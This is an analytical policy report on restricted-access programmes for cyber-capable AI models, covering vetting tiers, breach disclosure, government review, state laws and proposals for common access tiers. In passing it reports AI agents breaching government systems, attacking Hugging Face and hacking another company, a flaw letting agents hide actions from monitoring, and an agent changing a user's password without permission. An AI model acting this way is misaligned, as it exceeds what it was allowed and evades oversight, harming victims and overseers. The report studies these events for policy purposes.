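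OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the response "was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The EU's staged reports are designed to address this problem by allowing a short first warning, with details to follow.

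Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves credit for sending it, but his answer also shows how much the government depended on the company. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar Australian case, but the committee had no search of its own to compare with Anthropic's.

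According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI then told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, which Kwon attributed to new real-time monitoring. This was an improvement, but it came within weeks of a public scandal. A legal duty to disclose breaches would keep pressure on companies after public attention faded. OpenAI said it would support such a duty, and Australia is considering one.

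A notification deadline for OpenAI would not have prevented the delays inside the government. Services Australia's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They took more than five days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency with the most relevant expertise, and shut off access to the portal that evening. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September. A notification law needs to name a recipient who checks for reports at night and knows whom to alert.

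### Company expertise and company interest

The best argument for company-run access is that developers understand their models and can act quickly. But speed seems to depend on how much the decision-maker wants the result, whether it is a company or a government. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, while OpenAI took 29 days to send one email. ENISA waited more than three months to receive Mythos after being offered it, while the US government stopped access to two models in an evening.

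A developer's own experts can miss flaws that outsiders find. Between 21 July and 11 August, two non-profit evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal systems. The two researchers had no stake in the systems working, though they knew them far less well than OpenAI's engineers did. CNA reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards.

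Developers also have a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, shortly after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public at a valuation close to $1 trillion, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026). IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* cites Forrester analyst Jeff Pollard's point that AI companies need customers to buy subscriptions and use tokens. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic expanded the programme to benefit investors, and the water and power companies it added could benefit whatever its motive.

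Commercial interest can improve vetting, since an attack by an approved customer would be expensive and embarrassing for the company. It is less reliable when the harm falls on someone else and goes unnoticed. For example, a small clinic that gives up after being refused access does Anthropic almost no harm.

Because developers compete, a defender whom one company wrongly refused could have applied to another for a model of similar ability. IDM reports that in AISI's hardest hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were partners of both developers. A criminal could also have applied to both, so careful vetting by one company protects the public much less if its rival is careless.

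### Public authority, secrecy and hoarding

In a strategy paper published on the day of the June executive order, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. It also asked for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, the US government's civilian testing centre. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that such tests would favour large, well-funded developers such as OpenAI.

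The Medicare case supports the argument in one important respect, because the government disclosed more than OpenAI did. After a senator requested the records, an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of messages that show the government's handling of the breach almost hour by hour. OpenAI gave the inquiry an explanation for the 29 days before its email, but its internal messages from that period are not public.

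Government programmes are not necessarily open in this way. The US framework for reviewing models was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question is critical for Britain, which tests American models by agreement. Morrison Foerster notes in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) that officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers. That would help the people officials choose to tell, but a hospital would still not learn why it could not get a model.

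The worry that governments will hoard software flaws applies mainly to agencies that break into computers, because they can use unpatched flaws. It is much weaker for civilian bodies such as CISA and ENISA, as long as they don't pass reports on to intelligence agencies. The worry is therefore a good reason to give the work to civilian bodies, but it does little to justify leaving it to companies.

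Political influence is harder to remove. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, so outsiders could not rule out a political motive for the June suspension. Written reasons and an independent reviewer would help, but the same government would have to agree to both.

### Sector expertise and weak enforcement

ENISA and the EU institutions' response team, CERT-EU, used several AI models to examine 27 software projects for flaws. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. OpenAI had a reason to publicise the result because its models were among those used, but the maintainers who made the assessments usually know better than any outsider whether a report about their software is right.

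The usual complaint about sector-led schemes, that they cannot enforce their rules, matters less among members because they depend on each other. A Linux distributor that leaked a flaw could lose its place on Openwall's list and the advance warnings its users rely on. This threat does not work on organisations outside the group, such as a hospital that installs patches six months late.

Government-run schemes also often fail to get flaws fixed promptly. US agencies miss CISA's repair deadlines, and the EU's 24-hour reporting rule doesn't make suppliers write patches any faster. A community can reasonably decide how long to keep a flaw secret and who gets early notice. If lawmakers want hospitals to install patches on time, they need to make this a legal duty and pay for the staff to do it.

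### Who runs a scheme and what it controls

When Anthropic finds software flaws, it publishes deadlines and follows customs that researchers and software makers developed over decades, but it can refuse an applicant access to its models without a detailed explanation. Because the same company does both, the difference must come largely from what it controls in each role and the customs around that role.

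The US government shows the same pattern. It pays for the CVE catalogue, which has public rules for handling disputes, but in June it suspended Anthropic's models without a published standard for doing so.

Some secrecy also comes from the need to hide unpatched flaws, which Gold Eagle and Openwall's lists share. But Openwall publishes its entry rules and members, so this need doesn't fully explain why the Treasury has published neither for Gold Eagle.

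Who runs a programme matters most for enforcement. Companies can withdraw a service, communities can exclude a member, and governments can fine people who never agreed to take part. It also affects the risk that the operator will hoard flaws, since volunteers who repair Linux have little use for a flaw except to fix it.

### Mixed schemes

Anthropic and the US government review applicants for Specialized Access together, and each knows things the other doesn't. Anthropic can see how an organisation has used its models, while officials may know that a respectable testing firm works for a hostile intelligence service. But a refused applicant may not be able to tell who objected, since Anthropic could blame the government and the government could say the programme is Anthropic's.

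President Trump's June order offers other developers a similar arrangement for choosing trusted partners. It would be fairer for developers and officials to make separate decisions than to decide jointly, because a refused applicant would at least know whose decision to challenge. The developer could decide whether an applicant needs the model, and officials could then have ten working days to object in writing on security grounds. If they did not object, the applicant would get access.

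Anthropic already relies partly on outside bodies' judgement for Red Team Access. As evidence, testing firms can offer CVE numbering authority status, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams) or a recognised testing accreditation. The issuing bodies have their own procedures, and a firm that fails to get one credential can try for another. Established firms get these credentials more easily, so Anthropic's separate route for smaller testers is important.

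METR and Redwood's visit to OpenAI was another mixed arrangement, in which outsiders did the checking and the company controlled publication. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, let OpenAI remove sensitive information and could not independently disclose what it had removed. They had not verified the repairs. The visit was valuable to OpenAI, but the public mostly learned that there had been problems and that OpenAI considered them fixed. Sending the full report to a civilian regulator would be a substantial improvement and would not require OpenAI to publish anything an attacker could use.

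Governments are also starting to use the programmes. OpenAI has given its cyber models to ENISA and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. OpenAI says that ENISA found four flaws in software used across EU institutions and that fixes for all four have been published. Poland's response team used the models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router operating system and coordinated their disclosure with MikroTik, which released fixes.

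These are good results, and the public bodies behind them reported the flaws instead of keeping them. But the arrangement makes supervision more awkward, because the European Commission may one day have to investigate OpenAI or Anthropic while an EU agency relies on their models to protect EU institutions. ENISA has tested both companies' models, so if it lost access to one company's, it would still have the other's.

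## What other developers have copied, and what the law requires of them

In June 2026 Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* described the access programmes as a new power centre, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. At the time only Anthropic and OpenAI ran such programmes for their leading models. Google started one over the summer, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released their models to the public.

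### Google's Fairwind Program

On 21 July Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of its small, cheap and fast Flash model with extra training in finding, checking and patching flaws. Google limited the pilot to governments and trusted partners. On 2 September it opened a larger scheme, the Fairwind Program, with a successor model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. According to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), the scheme had more than 650 partners, over three times as many as Glasswing had after its June expansion.

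Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others depend on. Members may let only their own security staff use the model, and must use protections such as multi-factor login. They may not resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. The hospital in the earlier examples could apply, since Google counts healthcare as critical infrastructure. Its engineer, applying alone, would not fit any priority group.

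Google released a public version of the same model on the same day. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, the public version has stricter safeguards against hacking than the restricted one. Google also says it prioritised repairing flaws over exploiting them when it developed the restricted model. On an outside test of patching, the restricted model succeeded at the first attempt on 47.2% of tasks, against 47.8% for a more expensive leading model. Google's Chrome team found that it produced 2.6 times as many correct patches as the best commercial models. These are Google's figures for its own product. If they hold up elsewhere, the focus on patching is useful, because maintainers have a much greater shortage of patches than of reported flaws.

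*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Arab News) reports that on 30 September Google released Gemini 4 Argon, a more powerful general model, only to vetted cybersecurity experts, and that it voluntarily gave the US government early access. Vetted defenders got the model without its cyber guardrails, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Google said that early testers had used the model to find a flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals around the world, and that other advanced models had missed it.

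The restriction lasted 13 days. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 13 October that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model. Thirteen days is long enough to scan a lot of code but often too short to repair it. Anthropic had reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so a defender who found one on Argon's first day might still have been waiting for the patch when the public got the model. Google built the model to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks, so public users should not have had all the capabilities the testers had.

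### Meta, xAI and Moonshot

Meta released its model Muse Spark to the public in April, a day after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists cybersecurity as one of three areas of catastrophic risk, but Meta had less cyber capability to restrict. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model solved four of six hard single tasks at least once but could not complete a full attack on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark Anthropic later used to test its own tiers. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* also says that the model complied with fewer requests for cyber misuse than comparable models.

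That justification may not cover Meta's later models. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a report from August in which Meta said its AI had hacked another company.

xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) on 7 April, the day of the Glasswing announcement. It assessed the model's cyber capabilities under a framework it had written in 2025. Neither Meta nor xAI appears to run an access programme for defenders like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

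Moonshot went furthest in the other direction. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled the release of the model's weights for 27 July. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and change it. The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use their copies, and it can't take the copies back. It can't rely on the model's built-in refusals either, because users can remove them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from an older Meta model for less than $200 of computing. Attackers might not need to do this with Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI.

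### Copying, coincidence or pressure

The news agency AFP, in a report carried by Arab News, wrote that Google's cautious release of Argon mirrored Anthropic's approach. There is some reason to think Google copied it, because Google was one of the first Glasswing partners and its staff had months of experience inside Anthropic's programme before they launched their own. But Google does not credit Anthropic in its announcements of its restricted models, and the partnership shows only that Google had the opportunity to copy the approach.

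There is better evidence that the companies were already moving towards restricting access. OpenAI had opened its Trusted Access pilot two months before Glasswing. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, records that by February every member of this industry body, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Under such a framework, a company adds safeguards when a model's capabilities cross a threshold, so companies whose models improve at about the same time can be expected to restrict them at about the same time. Google had been expanding its framework since 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). It added further capability levels on 17 April, only ten days after the Glasswing launch, which is a short time to design a response to a competitor.

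Government pressure is a third possible cause. Google's pilot began three weeks after the US government withdrew the directive that had suspended Anthropic's models, and less than four weeks after OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, events any developer would have noticed. Google calls its cooperation over Argon voluntary, and there is no public sign that officials asked it to withhold the model from general release.

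Most likely, Google would have restricted these models anyway, and its rivals' programmes and the events of June affected how and when it did so. The three companies' programmes share several features.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Levels of access | Three vetted tiers above public access | Two vetted tiers above public access | One vetted level above public access |
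| Selected early partners | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Route for individuals | Lowest tier only | Lower tier, with a few exceptions | None in the launch announcement |
| Published admission criteria | Detailed list of evidence, but no promise of approval | Broad factors | Priority groups |
| Outside audit of admissions | None published | None published | None in the launch announcement |
| Appeal against refusal | None published | None published | None in the launch announcement |

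Vetting, tiers and partner groups help a developer keep attackers out and serve valuable customers, so each company had its own reasons to adopt them. Outside audits or appeals would mainly help the people a developer turns away, and would let others question its decisions. No competitor had put pressure on Google by offering either.

### How long a restriction can work

A restriction gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. If that lag holds for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, a freely downloadable equivalent would appear between early August and early November.

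AISI and CAISI's test of Kimi K3 shows why a single figure for the lag can mislead. At the end of March, no public model could finish the simulated attack on a company that Britain's NCSC described. Kimi K3, an open-weight model launched less than four months later, finished AISI's version in one of ten attempts. That comparison puts it less than four months behind the best public models, though the two simulations may have differed in difficulty.

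Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the previous best open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. A model that can sometimes break into a weakly defended network may still be unable to attack a modern browser.

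These results may overstate the advantage an attacker would gain from using a closed model instead of an open-weight one. The testers switched off safeguards in the American models that an ordinary criminal would face. An open-weight model that scores lower but rarely refuses may already be more useful to that criminal. The overall score for Kimi K3 is also quite uncertain because it rests on a single benchmark.

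On 2 June Anthropic also forecast that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. That period began on 2 December 2026 and ends on 2 June 2027. OpenAI was ahead of this forecast. Its GPT-5.5 was already available in May and did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest hacking tasks, and its GPT-6 Astra went further by September. By Google's own assessment, Argon has a leading ability to find and fix critical flaws.

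Two or three companies are fewer than "many", and they added safeguards before releasing their models to the public. The more worrying part of the forecast, an unprotected model as capable as Mythos, had not come true with Kimi K3 in July, but it still could before June.

Anthropic's plans changed faster than its forecast implied. In the same post, it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Within ten days, it released Fable 5 to the public with hacking work blocked. Defenders who planned around a long restriction would have had little time to adjust.

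A short head start also pushes defenders to rush patches, which can cause damage. In mid-November, failures hit airlines, banks and Microsoft services. US officials found no evidence that the failures were connected or that cyberattacks had caused them. Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed systems, according to a report cited in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026).

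### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, made several of the developers' existing practices mandatory. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

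The act sets no rules on whom a developer must admit to an access programme or how it must treat applicants it refuses. The act does cover some restricted releases. Under its definition, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for another party to use, unless it does so mainly for development or evaluation. Giving a new model to a group of partners to scan their own software therefore seems to require a report, even if the public can't use the model.

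The act's definition of catastrophic risk fits these programmes poorly. For cyberattacks, it covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight" and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If a criminal got through a developer's vetting and directed the model, step by step, in an attack on the hospital, a human would be in control and the damage would probably be far below the threshold. The developer would probably not have to report the attack as a critical safety incident, even though its vetting had failed to stop the kind of misuse it was meant to prevent.

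New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. Both require large developers to publish their safety measures, but New York's gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been closer to a rule on access, since it could have kept a model from everyone, but lawmakers dropped it from the final act. Like California's law, the act lets developers decide who can use their models.

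Other acts deal with checks on developers and do not address a defender's right to use a model. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of developers. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both acts of 2026, concern the people who do the checking. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify a developer's safety measures, and AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency.

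They could still affect access indirectly. If a developer's safety plan relies on admitting only vetted users, an auditor checking compliance with the plan would have to examine the vetting. Developers could make this more likely by writing their admission criteria into their published frameworks. But they would then risk penalties for ignoring those criteria, which gives them a reason to keep the frameworks vague.

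ASPI, citing Politico, reports that Newsom proposed going further in November. State officials could intervene in a company's work if they thought its models were at risk of going rogue, and would place independent safety monitors inside AI companies. The state would also pursue "emergency brakes" to shut down dangerous models. These measures would give California more control over whether anyone can use a model, but they would not help a hospital that a developer had refused access.

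### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day before Google announced Argon, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord in which the companies promised to police the risks of their own systems. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

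The accord brings outside auditors into companies that do not publish audits of whom they admit. Auditors of a company's internal controls might look at how it vets users, but the reported commitments concern the company's own conduct and do not include a right of access or appeal. If the companies published the auditors' findings, outsiders could at least learn whether anyone had checked the vetting.

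### Do voluntary schemes lead to regulation or replace it?

California's SB 53 supports the view that voluntary schemes prepare the way for law. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks when the law made publication compulsory. Lawmakers had examples to look at, and the companies had less reason to fight a duty they were mostly meeting. The law also stops a company from quietly abandoning the practice when a competitor gets ahead.

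Some executives instead present voluntary restraint as a reason not to legislate. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in September that companies would face serious legal and financial consequences if their models caused harm, and that users would abandon systems they couldn't trust. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called safety an engineering matter and said market pressure would hold companies accountable, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

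Zuckerberg's example was Muse, a personal agent that operates apps for its users, which Meta had delayed for several months for safety checks. But the Indian Express article *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* cites three people with knowledge of an August meeting, who said that Zuckerberg feared losing ground to a rival agent from a 14-person startup and decided that Muse was ready despite the risks. In recent tests, Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta denied that pressure from the startup drove the decision. If the three people are right, commercial pressure ended Meta's restraint. Muse is an ordinary product, not a hacking model, but developers of both face the same pressure.

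Lawsuits have more force. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the attack was one of more than 80 incidents caused by testing models without adequate safeguards, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026). But a lawsuit comes after the harm and needs an identifiable victim. A clinic that couldn't get access to a model and was later hacked would find it very hard to prove that the model would have prevented the attack.

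States have legislated despite voluntary schemes, and Newsom proposed stronger powers less than two months after the accord. But state laws mainly require testing and disclosure that developers were already doing. Developers have not offered appeals or audits of their admissions decisions, so lawmakers have had no such practice to copy. The people who would benefit are scattered, and most don't know they were left out.

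### Common access tiers

Toh and Jain propose that regulators or national AI safety institutes should decide who may use each kind of model. The first tier, for learning, would be open to everyone, including anonymous users. The second, for research and development, would require identity checks that become stricter as models become more capable. The third would cover the most powerful models, which only vetted organisations with a legitimate need could use. The operator would keep records and could withdraw access, and nobody could download these models' weights.

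An official would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a modest coding model that can act for days without supervision could end up in the third tier because of its autonomy alone. This is cautious, but it classifies whole systems, whereas Anthropic's tiers classify the work a user may do with one. If Mythos were in the third tier, an independent researcher who only wanted to look for missing length checks would need an organisation's backing.

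A shared system would let the hospital prove its identity once instead of applying separately to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a public body could hear its appeal. It would also make mistakes more serious. A defender whom one company wrongly refuses can now try another, but under common tiers a wrong refusal could shut the defender out everywhere, and a criminal who passed one check could use every company's models. A regulator could limit the damage by setting common criteria and hearing appeals while leaving the first decision to each developer.

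The proposal is weakest for open-weight models. Toh and Jain suggest that an international standards body could publish the tiers, as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the internet's technical rules. Network companies follow those rules because their equipment would otherwise not connect to everyone else's. Moonshot would lose nothing comparable by ignoring an access tier, and its users could download the next Kimi model before any regulator had classified it.
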